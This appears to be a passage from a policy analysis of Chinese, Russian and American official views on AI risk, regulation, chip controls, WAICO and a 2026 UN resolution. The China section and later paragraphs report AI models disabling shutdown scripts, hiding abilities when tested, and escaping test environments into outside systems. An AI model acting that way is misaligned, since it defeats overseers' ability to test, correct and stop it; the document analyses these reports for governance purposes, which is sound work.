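Version 2.0 of the framework kept the scenario and made it more abrupt, warning of "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" that would lead AI to vie with humanity for control (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025) reports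 the circuit breakers and notes that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer describes the danger as only a future one. It cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down and that others hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into outside systems to improve their test scores. This closely matches the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation. The framework lists these behaviors among the inherent risks of models, along with false outputs and poor training data, so it treats them as existing engineering faults.

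In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list also included risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also promises to "actively study" common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is the closest the framework's statement of principles comes to an offer to negotiate about the worst outcomes, though it commits China only to study. The same paragraph of the framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

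### What *ānquán* and "loss of control" cover

The word *ānquán* in each framework's title can mean "safety" or "security". TC260 translates it as "safety", but much of the content would strike an English reader as security. One sentence of version 1.0 uses *ānquán* for the safety of citizens' lives and property, for national security and for "ideological security". Its list of "AI safety risks" also includes foreign restrictions on exports of chips, software and tools.

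Translations differ even for a single speech. In Xinhua's translation, Xi promised in July 2026 to make AI "safe, secure and controllable", while in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) he promised to make it "safe, reliable and controllable". Elsewhere in the speech, Xinhua translates *ānquán* as "secure". TC260 later adopted the phrase containing that word as a guiding principle for a document with "safety" in its English title.

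This matters for agreements as well as for translators. If China and the United States agreed to cooperate on "AI safety", Chinese negotiators could argue in good faith that the term covered the supply of chips. American negotiators would probably see that as changing the subject.

"Loss of control" also has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary distinguishes a machine that fails to work according to rules or human wishes from a loss of people's ability to manage it. Chinese officials use the phrase for both, and for other things. In version 1.0, TC260 applied it to failures in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis caused by improper use or outside attack. Version 2.0 includes a warning about loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons,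 which is a danger of misuse. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore overstate Chinese officials' concern about AI that people cannot stop.

### The dangers that get more attention

Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as smaller influences. They expect this to continue even though officials now pay more attention to extreme risks. TC260's drafters also worry about "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of AI to spread propaganda, interfere in other countries' affairs and shape public values.

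Cyberattack has become a much more prominent concern. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. The next day TC260 published version 3.0, in which it warned that agents pursuing legitimate tasks might start attacks on their own. A rule to contain runaway agents would help every country, whereas Chen was worried about tools that a rival could use against China. He called for stronger AI security at home.

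The 2023 Initiative and versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework all mention the danger of depending on foreign chips. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to hold back others' development. In version 3.0, it accused them of exploiting a technological monopoly and added services to the things that might be cut off. The Chinese government can build its own supply of chips or persuade the United States to sell them, but it cannot remove this danger by regulating its own companies.

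Version 2.0 also paid more attention to jobs and social stability. It warned that AI weakens the value of labour and sharply reduces demand for traditional workers, according to Jiang, and that disorderly construction of data centres was using up electricity, land and water. Such problems could make a government want to slow the spread of AI at home, but they give it little reason to seek a treaty.

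The dangers here that China and the United States most clearly share are runaway AI agents and terrorists' access to weapons knowledge. Both have become more prominent in the frameworks since 2024.

### What the rules require of companies

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s measures on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The CAC has registered hundreds of services. The requirement depends on a service's possible influence on the public, so a company can train a far more capable model for its own use without registering it.

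TC260 had considered a different trigger in version 1.0, where it recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold" and requiring protections throughout their design, testing and use. A binding rule of that kind would have been a first step towards licensing frontier AI. In version 2.0 the committee instead proposed grading systems by their level of intelligence, how they are used and at what scale. Ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. It left individual regulators to adapt the grades to their own sectors.

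Officials have moved fastest where the danger concerns information. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan for standards based on it, and standards on labelling were among the first to take effect. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Officials also acted early on technical dependence. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) includes a security check on the supply chain for models' hardware and software that was not in the October 2023 draft.

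The CAC and other agencies addressed loss of control more directly in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents and named "operational loss of control" as one of the risks. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. Unlike the earlier frameworks, the guidelines turn this concern into instructions for companies. Their effect will depend on enforcement, and an instruction to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce.

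Testing for catastrophic risks is at an earlier stage. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a voluntary framework for frontier risks, with "red lines" that models should not cross in areas such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments but do not require them.

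Chinese companies have not obviously filled the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (July 2025), a review of safeguards against models that pursue goals of their own, found no public control plan and no safeguards at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. DeepSeek may have had safeguards it had not published. Still, it would have had some reason to prepare an answer if it expected its regulator to ask about loss of control.

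### Has any rule slowed frontier development?

None of these rules requires a company to stop training at a certain level of capability or limits the computing power it may use. Registration can delay a chatbot's launch, and filtering political content takes money and staff, but neither stops a laboratory from building its next model. American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier development far more than any Chinese safety rule has.

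China has deliberately kept its AI safety governance framework non-binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and was instead keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reported that when version 3.0 appeared, the law scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese viewers that it was guidance and would not hold back innovation. He added that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A stricter law remains possible, since a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

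The government is promoting the use of AI while it studies an AI law. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy called "AI Plus" to spread AI throughout society. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, describes the hoped-for result as a "flywheel" in which innovation drives use and use drives innovation. The State Council wants adoption of new-generation devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

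Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), from the July conference in Shanghai, goes further and calls for a new "token economy" based on large language models and led by AI agents. Only two months earlier, Chinese regulators had warned that agents might get out of control. A government that feared loss of control above all else would probably not set a target for putting agents nearly everywhere within five years. The regulators may believe that good engineering will keep the agents safe, and they may be right.

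A country can adopt AI widely without racing to build the most capable system. If it expects most of its gains from using AI in factories and hospitals, it would lose less from a cap on frontier models than a country whose companies depend on selling them. AI Plus could therefore make a cap easier for China to accept, provided existing models were good enough for its purposes and the cap also applied to the United States. Chinese officials have not made that argument in any of these documents.

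### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic effort into a new institution than into any particular limit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

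The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, says the organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. The organisation also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Shared standards could later lead to shared tests, the third step of commitment, but none of these functions would require a member to hold back a model.

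Membership is a more serious obstacle. India's World noted that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country had joined or was likely to, although The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation. Without the United States, a cap agreed in WAICO would slow China but not its main rival. WAICO is much better suited to deciding whose technology poorer countries adopt than to setting limits on AI.

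### Are the warnings sincere?

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study China at the Carnegie Endowment, see a real change in how Chinese specialists think. They argue that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers, despite its official English translation. The CAC released it during China's own cybersecurity week, and China promoted AI adoption instead at the United Nations a week later. Version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. Alibaba, Huawei, leading universities and the government's main technical bodies all contributed to version 2.0. This is good evidence that the warnings aren't only for show, since a government gains little by faking concern to its own engineers.

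The concern most likely reached officials through scientists. Three prominent Chinese academics, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work. Xue has led the government's expert committee on AI governance. Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese work on safety, has documented growing research on frontier risks.

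The idea also appears in work from the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher there, used a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a metaphor and proposed designing safeguards around the worst case. A student's article is not policy, and Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many debates among scholars seemed to have limited influence on policymaking.

Sceptics see the same documents as diplomacy, because talk of safety lets China present itself as a responsible power and American chip controls as a threat to everyone's development. The accompanying offers are aimed at poorer countries. In his July 2026 speech, Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin,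 described WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the United Nations, though its founding agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter. *Two Symphonies, One World*, published in the unsigned newsletter foreignaffairsinfo, argued that free Chinese models also give China power, because poor countries will build on whatever is free.

These facts don't settle whether China's worry about AI is sincere. China would object to chip controls and court developing countries whether or not its leaders feared that humans could lose control of AI.

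The timing is more useful, because official warnings about loss of control became sharper just after China's position had improved. According to Jiang, the drafters of version 2.0 said they had updated it because of unexpected breakthroughs in reasoning models and in efficient open models. Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek, had produced some of the most striking of these. If officials had voiced alarm mainly to slow the leading country, we would expect them to have toned it down as China caught up.

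A stronger point against the sceptics is that the Initiative, the framework's principles and Xi's speech do not demand a pause, the obvious request for a country that wanted its rival to stop. In September 2026, when Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The paper may have been objecting to the politics around the proposal. Chinese television presented the calls as coming from American executives who also described a Chinese lead as a risk to their country's security. But an American slowdown would have helped China catch up, and we might expect a government that was using safety for that purpose to welcome the suggestion.

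Even sincere concern about AI would not by itself make China willing to accept limits. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the government still weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that version 2.0 did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. They also pointed out that AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control. Leaders who have spent decades keeping China under the party's control have good reason to take that danger seriously, but also to deal with it through their own regulators rather than let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

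Decisions that required China to give something up would be better evidence. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the CAC investigated and made Moonshot change or withdraw the model, it would be imposing a loss on a leading Chinese developer over a danger unrelated to political content. The evidence would be stronger still if the CAC required models to be tested for loss of control before release and had the power to refuse release, especially if it introduced this requirement without publicity abroad.

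Relaxing American chip controls would be another test of whether China's concern is sincere. If Chinese warnings then faded, the sceptics would have been largely right. If the warnings continued and China spent more on testing, the case for sincerity would be much stronger. Other governments could find out whether the concern extends to limits by offering China a cap that bound it and the United States equally and left the chip controls in place. Acceptance would show that China was willing to give up some capability to reduce the danger, though refusal would prove little.

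## What do Russian officials fear from AI?

Russian officials mostly fear that foreigners will control the AI on which Russia depends. Vladimir Putin warns more often that others will use AI against Russia than that people might lose control of it. He has also spoken of machines that make their own decisions, but he has proposed no limit in response.

### Putin's statements from 2017 to 2026

In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*, takes this to mean that he has long seen AI as a path to dominance. But Putin also told the students that nobody should gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge of AI as it shares nuclear technology. His later speeches are closer to these remarks. Russia did not take the lead, and his main complaint became other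 countries' monopoly on AI.

Putin said in November 2023 that the West must not have a monopoly on AI, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He was speaking at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by the state-owned bank Sber. He objected on cultural as well as economic grounds, saying that some Western search systems and models ignored the Russian language and Russian culture. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) quotes him calling such models "xenophobic" and asking for Russian ones rooted in "traditional culture".

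Two years later, at the same conference, Putin combined the economic and cultural complaints. He said that Russia could not permit "a critical dependence on systems controlled by others", and that this was a matter of state, technological and even "value-based" sovereignty (Sputnik, *Russia cannot be dependent on foreign AI networks*, 2025). He was concerned about values because, he said, large language models can influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

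An RT headline from August 2026, which said Putin was not afraid of threats from AI, seems to contradict all this, but it was based on a joke he made about his own courage. At a meeting with students and young scientists in Novosibirsk, Putin asked what threats AI might create. One student answered that he had nothing to fear, and Putin replied with a smile that he had never been afraid of anything. We can learn almost nothing about his policy from this exchange, except perhaps that he thought the question worth asking.

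The Valdai speech of 1 October 2026 is more substantial. In it, "digital totalitarianism" refers to a fear about how people will use AI, which Putin attributed to experts, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. They worry that someone will use AI to "bring everyone to a common denominator" and strip people of their individuality, with algorithms tuned to serve particular people's interests. This would require the algorithms' owners to control them very well, so it is a different fear from losing control of AI.

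His remark in the same speech about AI that already makes decisions itself comes closer to a fear of losing control of AI. But he went on to ask how states that rely more and more on digital systems can protect their security and identity without cutting themselves off from the world's progress. His call for timely rules was also mild. According to RT, he said it "would be very good" to work them out in the interests of all humanity.

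Dependence was again the main theme of Putin's AI Journey speech on 26 November 2026. He warned that someone might press a button and stop everything, which Russia has already experienced in part. According to the broadcaster Moskva 24, he reminded his audience that foreign partners had left the Russian market and put businesses in a difficult position. Western software and equipment suppliers had left in large numbers after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a Russian official can find this danger believable without any theory about future AI.

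Putin also mentioned other dangers in November. He said that incidents involving AI were rising seriously around the world and that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands. He wanted effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses. But Sputnik reported that he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and attempts to block technologies, because blocking them "just cannot be done". If he believes this, better inspection would not persuade him to accept a cap on development, because he would expect the cap to fail anyway. The belief also suits Russia's interests, since the country is trying to catch up in AI.

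Russian diplomats have used much stronger language abroad. In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky, then a deputy envoy to the UN, said that technological rivalry without safeguards "could threaten humanity's existence", according to *Russia cautions against AI ‘arms race’* (2025). Putin emphasizes other things in his speeches to Russian developers, who would have to hold back.

### Policy and spending at home

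Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin approved in October 2019, includes safety and "technological sovereignty" among its principles. The safety principle forbids using AI to harm people deliberately and calls for minimising the risks of its use. Those risks could include loss of control, though the principle doesn't mention it. The sovereignty principle is more concrete and calls for using Russian AI in preference to foreign AI.

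Putin revised the strategy, which runs to 2030, in February 2024. The previous November, he had promised a much more ambitious version that would fund supercomputers and education and focus on generative AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said Putin wanted Russia to be a global leader in both creating AI and using it widely, the Moscow university HSE reported. In November 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy again to extend it to 2036 and spoke of the need for better regulation, according to the newspaper Izvestia.

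The Russian government published a draft federal law on AI on 18 March 2026. According to its title, the law would regulate the *application* of AI, so it mainly covers how people use these systems rather than how capable developers may make them.

Officials have put far more effort into independence. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, Putin demanded that developers carry out every stage of building and training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, without foreign algorithm libraries. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the meeting also linked AI to national defence. Putin wants the armed forces and the security services to use only Russian AI. He has also ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants to power AI, an idea he had promoted a year earlier, according to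 Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

These sunk costs make the fear of dependence much easier to believe than the warnings about autonomous machines. But not all of this spending is evidence of that fear, because Western sanctions would push Russia towards its own models even if its leaders were relaxed about foreign ones.

Dependence and foreign values also call for different remedies. If a Russian company downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, nobody abroad can switch the model off, but it may still carry the values its developers trained into it. Lenta.ru reports that Putin intends to keep backing "sovereign" foundation models, which address both problems but cost much more. His support for the more expensive option suggests that he takes foreign models' influence on Russian opinion seriously, and does not merely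 cite it to justify an industrial policy.

He applies the same reasoning to safety. In November, according to RT, he said Russia must decide for itself what safety, quality and behaviour to require of its foundation models. A government with this view can still test its models strictly, but it will not readily let foreigners test them or accept a common standard that it did not help to write. Shared tests therefore look difficult for Russia.

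Putin also said in November that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive, that their commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and that the banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He may be right about the banks, and he may also be playing down a race that Russia lacks the money to win. Either way, he treated the leading American models as a doubtful investment, not as machines that might escape human control.

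### The resolution of November 2026

Russia's largest diplomatic effort on AI in 2026 was a draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft concerns two bodies the Assembly created in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It was meant to review their first year and confirm that governments supported them, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

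Russia also included several development goals in the draft. RAPSI lists a central coordinating role for the UN, technology transfer, preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide. Most of these follow directly from worries Putin has expressed in speeches. Russia also uses the draft to warn against a few states and corporations monopolizing AI, and the draft does not cover military uses, according to RT.

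Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia. It did not name China as a co-sponsor, although Russia and China had both signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization four months earlier.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN. Supporters made up 58% of the countries that voted for or against, but only 41% of the UN's 193 members. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

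| Government | Position | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| United Kingdom | Objected | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Ireland, for the EU | Objected | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks |
| Canada, for itself, Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedure |
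| Mexico | In favour | It asked others to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poor countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the next dialogue |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. The American objection probably refers to open-source AI, since RAPSI reports that critics accused the drafters of paying it too much attention. The critics also accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the summary by the dialogue's co-chairs. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said that his delegation had removed the most contentious passages, but this did not win over the Western governments.

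The provisions that these accounts describe set no limits. They do not oblige a government to hold back a model, test it before release or even report an accident. The closest to a limit is a clause that requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. A strict reader could use it to condemn some kinds of surveillance, but it names no forbidden use, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. An American-led resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024 had already used almost the same words.

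The resolution counts as talking, the lowest level of commitment. Russia also left out military uses of AI, for which its own consent would matter most.

### Equal access or delay?

Chumakov presented the resolution as a defence of countries that want to build their digital future without "diktat" from a few states and corporations. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, makes a serious argument for this view. She cites a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, on the dominance of a few multinational companies. She argues that because these companies hold most of the resources and infrastructure, their decisions in effect set the rules for everyone else. A country with no advanced AI of its own may still suffer from someone else's accident, so it would be reasonable for that country to want a say.

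Access could even help with safety, because a government without the computers or specialists to test a model must take the developer's word for what it can do. Cuba made a related argument in the committee, saying that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and setting the rules for it.

Access and safety can also conflict. Transferring advanced AI spreads any dangerous abilities it has, and one of the resolution's five sponsors was North Korea, whose hackers have stolen large sums to support its government. A Western official worried about misuse could support better translation tools for Burkina Faso and still refuse to promise technology transfer in general. If governments had to settle who gets the technology before agreeing on any safeguard, they might wait a very long time for one.

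In November, the Western delegations' stated objections were instead largely about process. Chumakov accused them of using tricks to postpone decisions on sharing technology and helping development. The EU replied, in effect, that Russia was trying to settle questions before governments had discussed them. Each side accused the other of damaging the same UN process, and neither was defending a limit on AI, so the vote is poor evidence of how much either side fears the technology.

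Russia's attachment to consensus also varies with the forum. In the Second Committee it accepted a divided vote, although Chumakov said that it had not meant to split the consensus on AI. On military AI it prefers a group of government experts who discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention and decide by consensus. Russia said in a 2025 submission to the UN, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, that it attached importance to military AI and wanted to keep discussing it in specialised forums. In a consensus body, one government can stop a text that nearly everybody else wants. When states vote instead, Russia can be almost alone in opposition. In 2024 only North Korea joined it in voting against a mild resolution on military AI that 165 states supported, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in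 Military Domain*.

### How much does Russia's consent matter?

Russia is well behind in computing power. According to its own strategy, its supercomputers had a combined capacity of 0.073 exaflops in 2022, and the target for 2030 was 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second). One American supercomputer, Frontier, had already passed 1 exaflop in 2022. Russian companies have their own language models, such as Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, but the strongest models come from the United States and the best open ones from China.

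Whether Russia's absence would ruin an agreement depends on what the agreement is for.

| Step | Could it work without Russia? |
|---|---|
| Talking | Yes, though Russia could obstruct some UN bodies |
| Incident warnings | Between Washington and Beijing, yes, but not for incidents that involve Russian forces |
| Shared tests | Largely, since the most capable models are American and Chinese |
| Bans on particular uses | Not for military uses, and least of all for nuclear weapons |
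| Caps or pauses | For now, if Russia cannot obtain enough advanced chips |

A cap on the most capable systems could start with the United States and China. Developers who wanted to avoid the cap might later move to Russia, which has energy and is planning more nuclear power but lacks chips. The cap would therefore need rules on selling chips to countries outside it, and China's willingness to enforce those rules would matter more than whether Russia signed.

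Russia's participation matters more for limits on military uses of AI than for limits on the most advanced models, because a government could cause a catastrophe by putting a fairly ordinary model in a dangerous place. Russia is fighting a large war, has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and wants Russian AI throughout its defence system. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be much less useful without Russia. In 2025 Russia voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, as did France, according to the UN. Russia can also veto any binding decision of the Security Council.

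Russia is weak at the frontier of AI, so it is surprising that neither Putin's speeches nor the November resolution includes a call for the leading countries to pause. Polyansky's warning in 2025 would have been a very good reason for one. In May 2026 Putin instead announced an alliance to bring together business leaders and scientists from several countries, according to *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). His deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin, offered to share Russian experience through the World AI Cooperation Organization.

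Russia's dependence on foreign technology is a plausible explanation, because Russia would gain more from access to that technology than from other countries' restraint. If the United States and China stopped developing AI today, Russia would still need chips and models that it cannot make as well as they can, and foreigners could still withhold them. A pause would help Russia catch up only if it could keep building in the meantime, and under a cap that applied to everyone, it might never catch up.

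The fear is therefore probably sincere, but it gives Russia little reason to accept limits. An agreement that combined limits with an assured supply of chips would address the fear more directly. But Western governments restrict chip sales to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and they are unlikely to offer such an agreement while the war continues.

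## How has the United States government moved between alarm and acceleration?

American companies build the most capable models and design most of the chips that train them, so the United States would give up more than any other country under a cap on advanced AI. No president has proposed one. In 2023 Joe Biden made developers tell the government about their largest models. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office in 2025. In June 2026 he created a voluntary substitute after a new model alarmed his security officials.

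### What Biden asked of developers

Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry, to demand information from companies. The reporting rules at first covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

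Biden's executive order reflected concern about loss of control as well as misuse. It gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. But a developer whose model had all three abilities only had to report them. The order gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release, so it set no limit on either.

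It was also fragile. Technology groups threatened to challenge it in court, according to the news site NOTUS. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 relied on cooperation instead. He told the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously themselves, or automate the development of other dangerous models. A companion document forbade agencies to use AI in ways that removed people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. This was a true limit, and Biden adopted it without asking for anything in return. He probably gave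 up little, because American commanders had shown no wish to hand over that decision to AI.

Much of the memorandum was about using AI faster. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it, he warned that the United States could squander its lead if its armed forces and spies were slow to adopt the technology. Two months later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, help repressive governments watch dissidents, and start a war by accident if algorithms in weapons malfunctioned. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* quotes him on all three. The Biden administration had included loss of control in an executive order, but it talked mostly about misuse and accidents when it addressed other governments.

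### Chip controls under two presidents

In October 2022 Biden's administration barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Sullivan had explained the aim a few weeks earlier, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

The chip controls fitted Biden's safety policy in that they could make caution at home less risky. A state that slows its rival has less to fear from slowing down itself. But the controls also hurt diplomacy, because they gave Chinese officials a reason to see American talk of safety as an excuse for containment. Xi's complaints about "overstretching the national security concept" show how readily Chinese leaders made that connection.

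In its last days, Biden's administration extended the controls to most of the world. It set quotas on chips for countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew these rules in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Trump has since been less consistent about China than his speeches suggest. In April 2025 he blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and in July he allowed them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales by saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* discussed that decision together with the split between Silicon Valley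 Republicans and the populists in Trump's movement. Lutnick may be right that a total ban would push China to make its own chips sooner, but the H200 sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing matters more than staying ahead.

Some members of Congress wanted to be tougher. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final law.

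### Repeal, Paris and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement.

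Vance's best argument was that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Rules with high fixed costs tend to favour firms that can afford lawyers and testers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the argument to Anthropic in October 2025. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. The argument gives officials reason to distrust a company's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

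Vance said in Paris that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not do the same. This is how a state reasons in an assurance game, and it suggests that at least part of his resistance to a pause comes from distrust of China. Inspection might reduce that distrust.

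The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its measures are grouped into innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, according to New Space Economy's *Trump signs executive order to promote advanced AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2026). Most of them would speed up development, for example by making it easier to build data centres. But officials also acknowledged in the plan that experts poorly understand how frontier models work internally and often cannot explain a particular output. They warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

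In response, the plan proposed research on controlling and interpreting AI, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The Commerce Department would do much of the testing through the former AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan gave federal agencies substantial work on catastrophic misuse but imposed no duty on the companies building the models.

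Trump made his most cooperative proposal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said AI could be dangerous as well as very useful, and that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The convention has no inspectors. The proposal would have used AI to police biological weapons without limiting AI itself, although a working system would have reduced one of the worst harms people could do with AI. The speech is also evidence that Trump does not oppose international verification in principle.

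### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws in software. NOTUS reported that the model alarmed the intelligence community and that the administration changed its tone on safety soon afterwards. On 30 April, according to Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find such flaws. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but deleted the details from its website within days.

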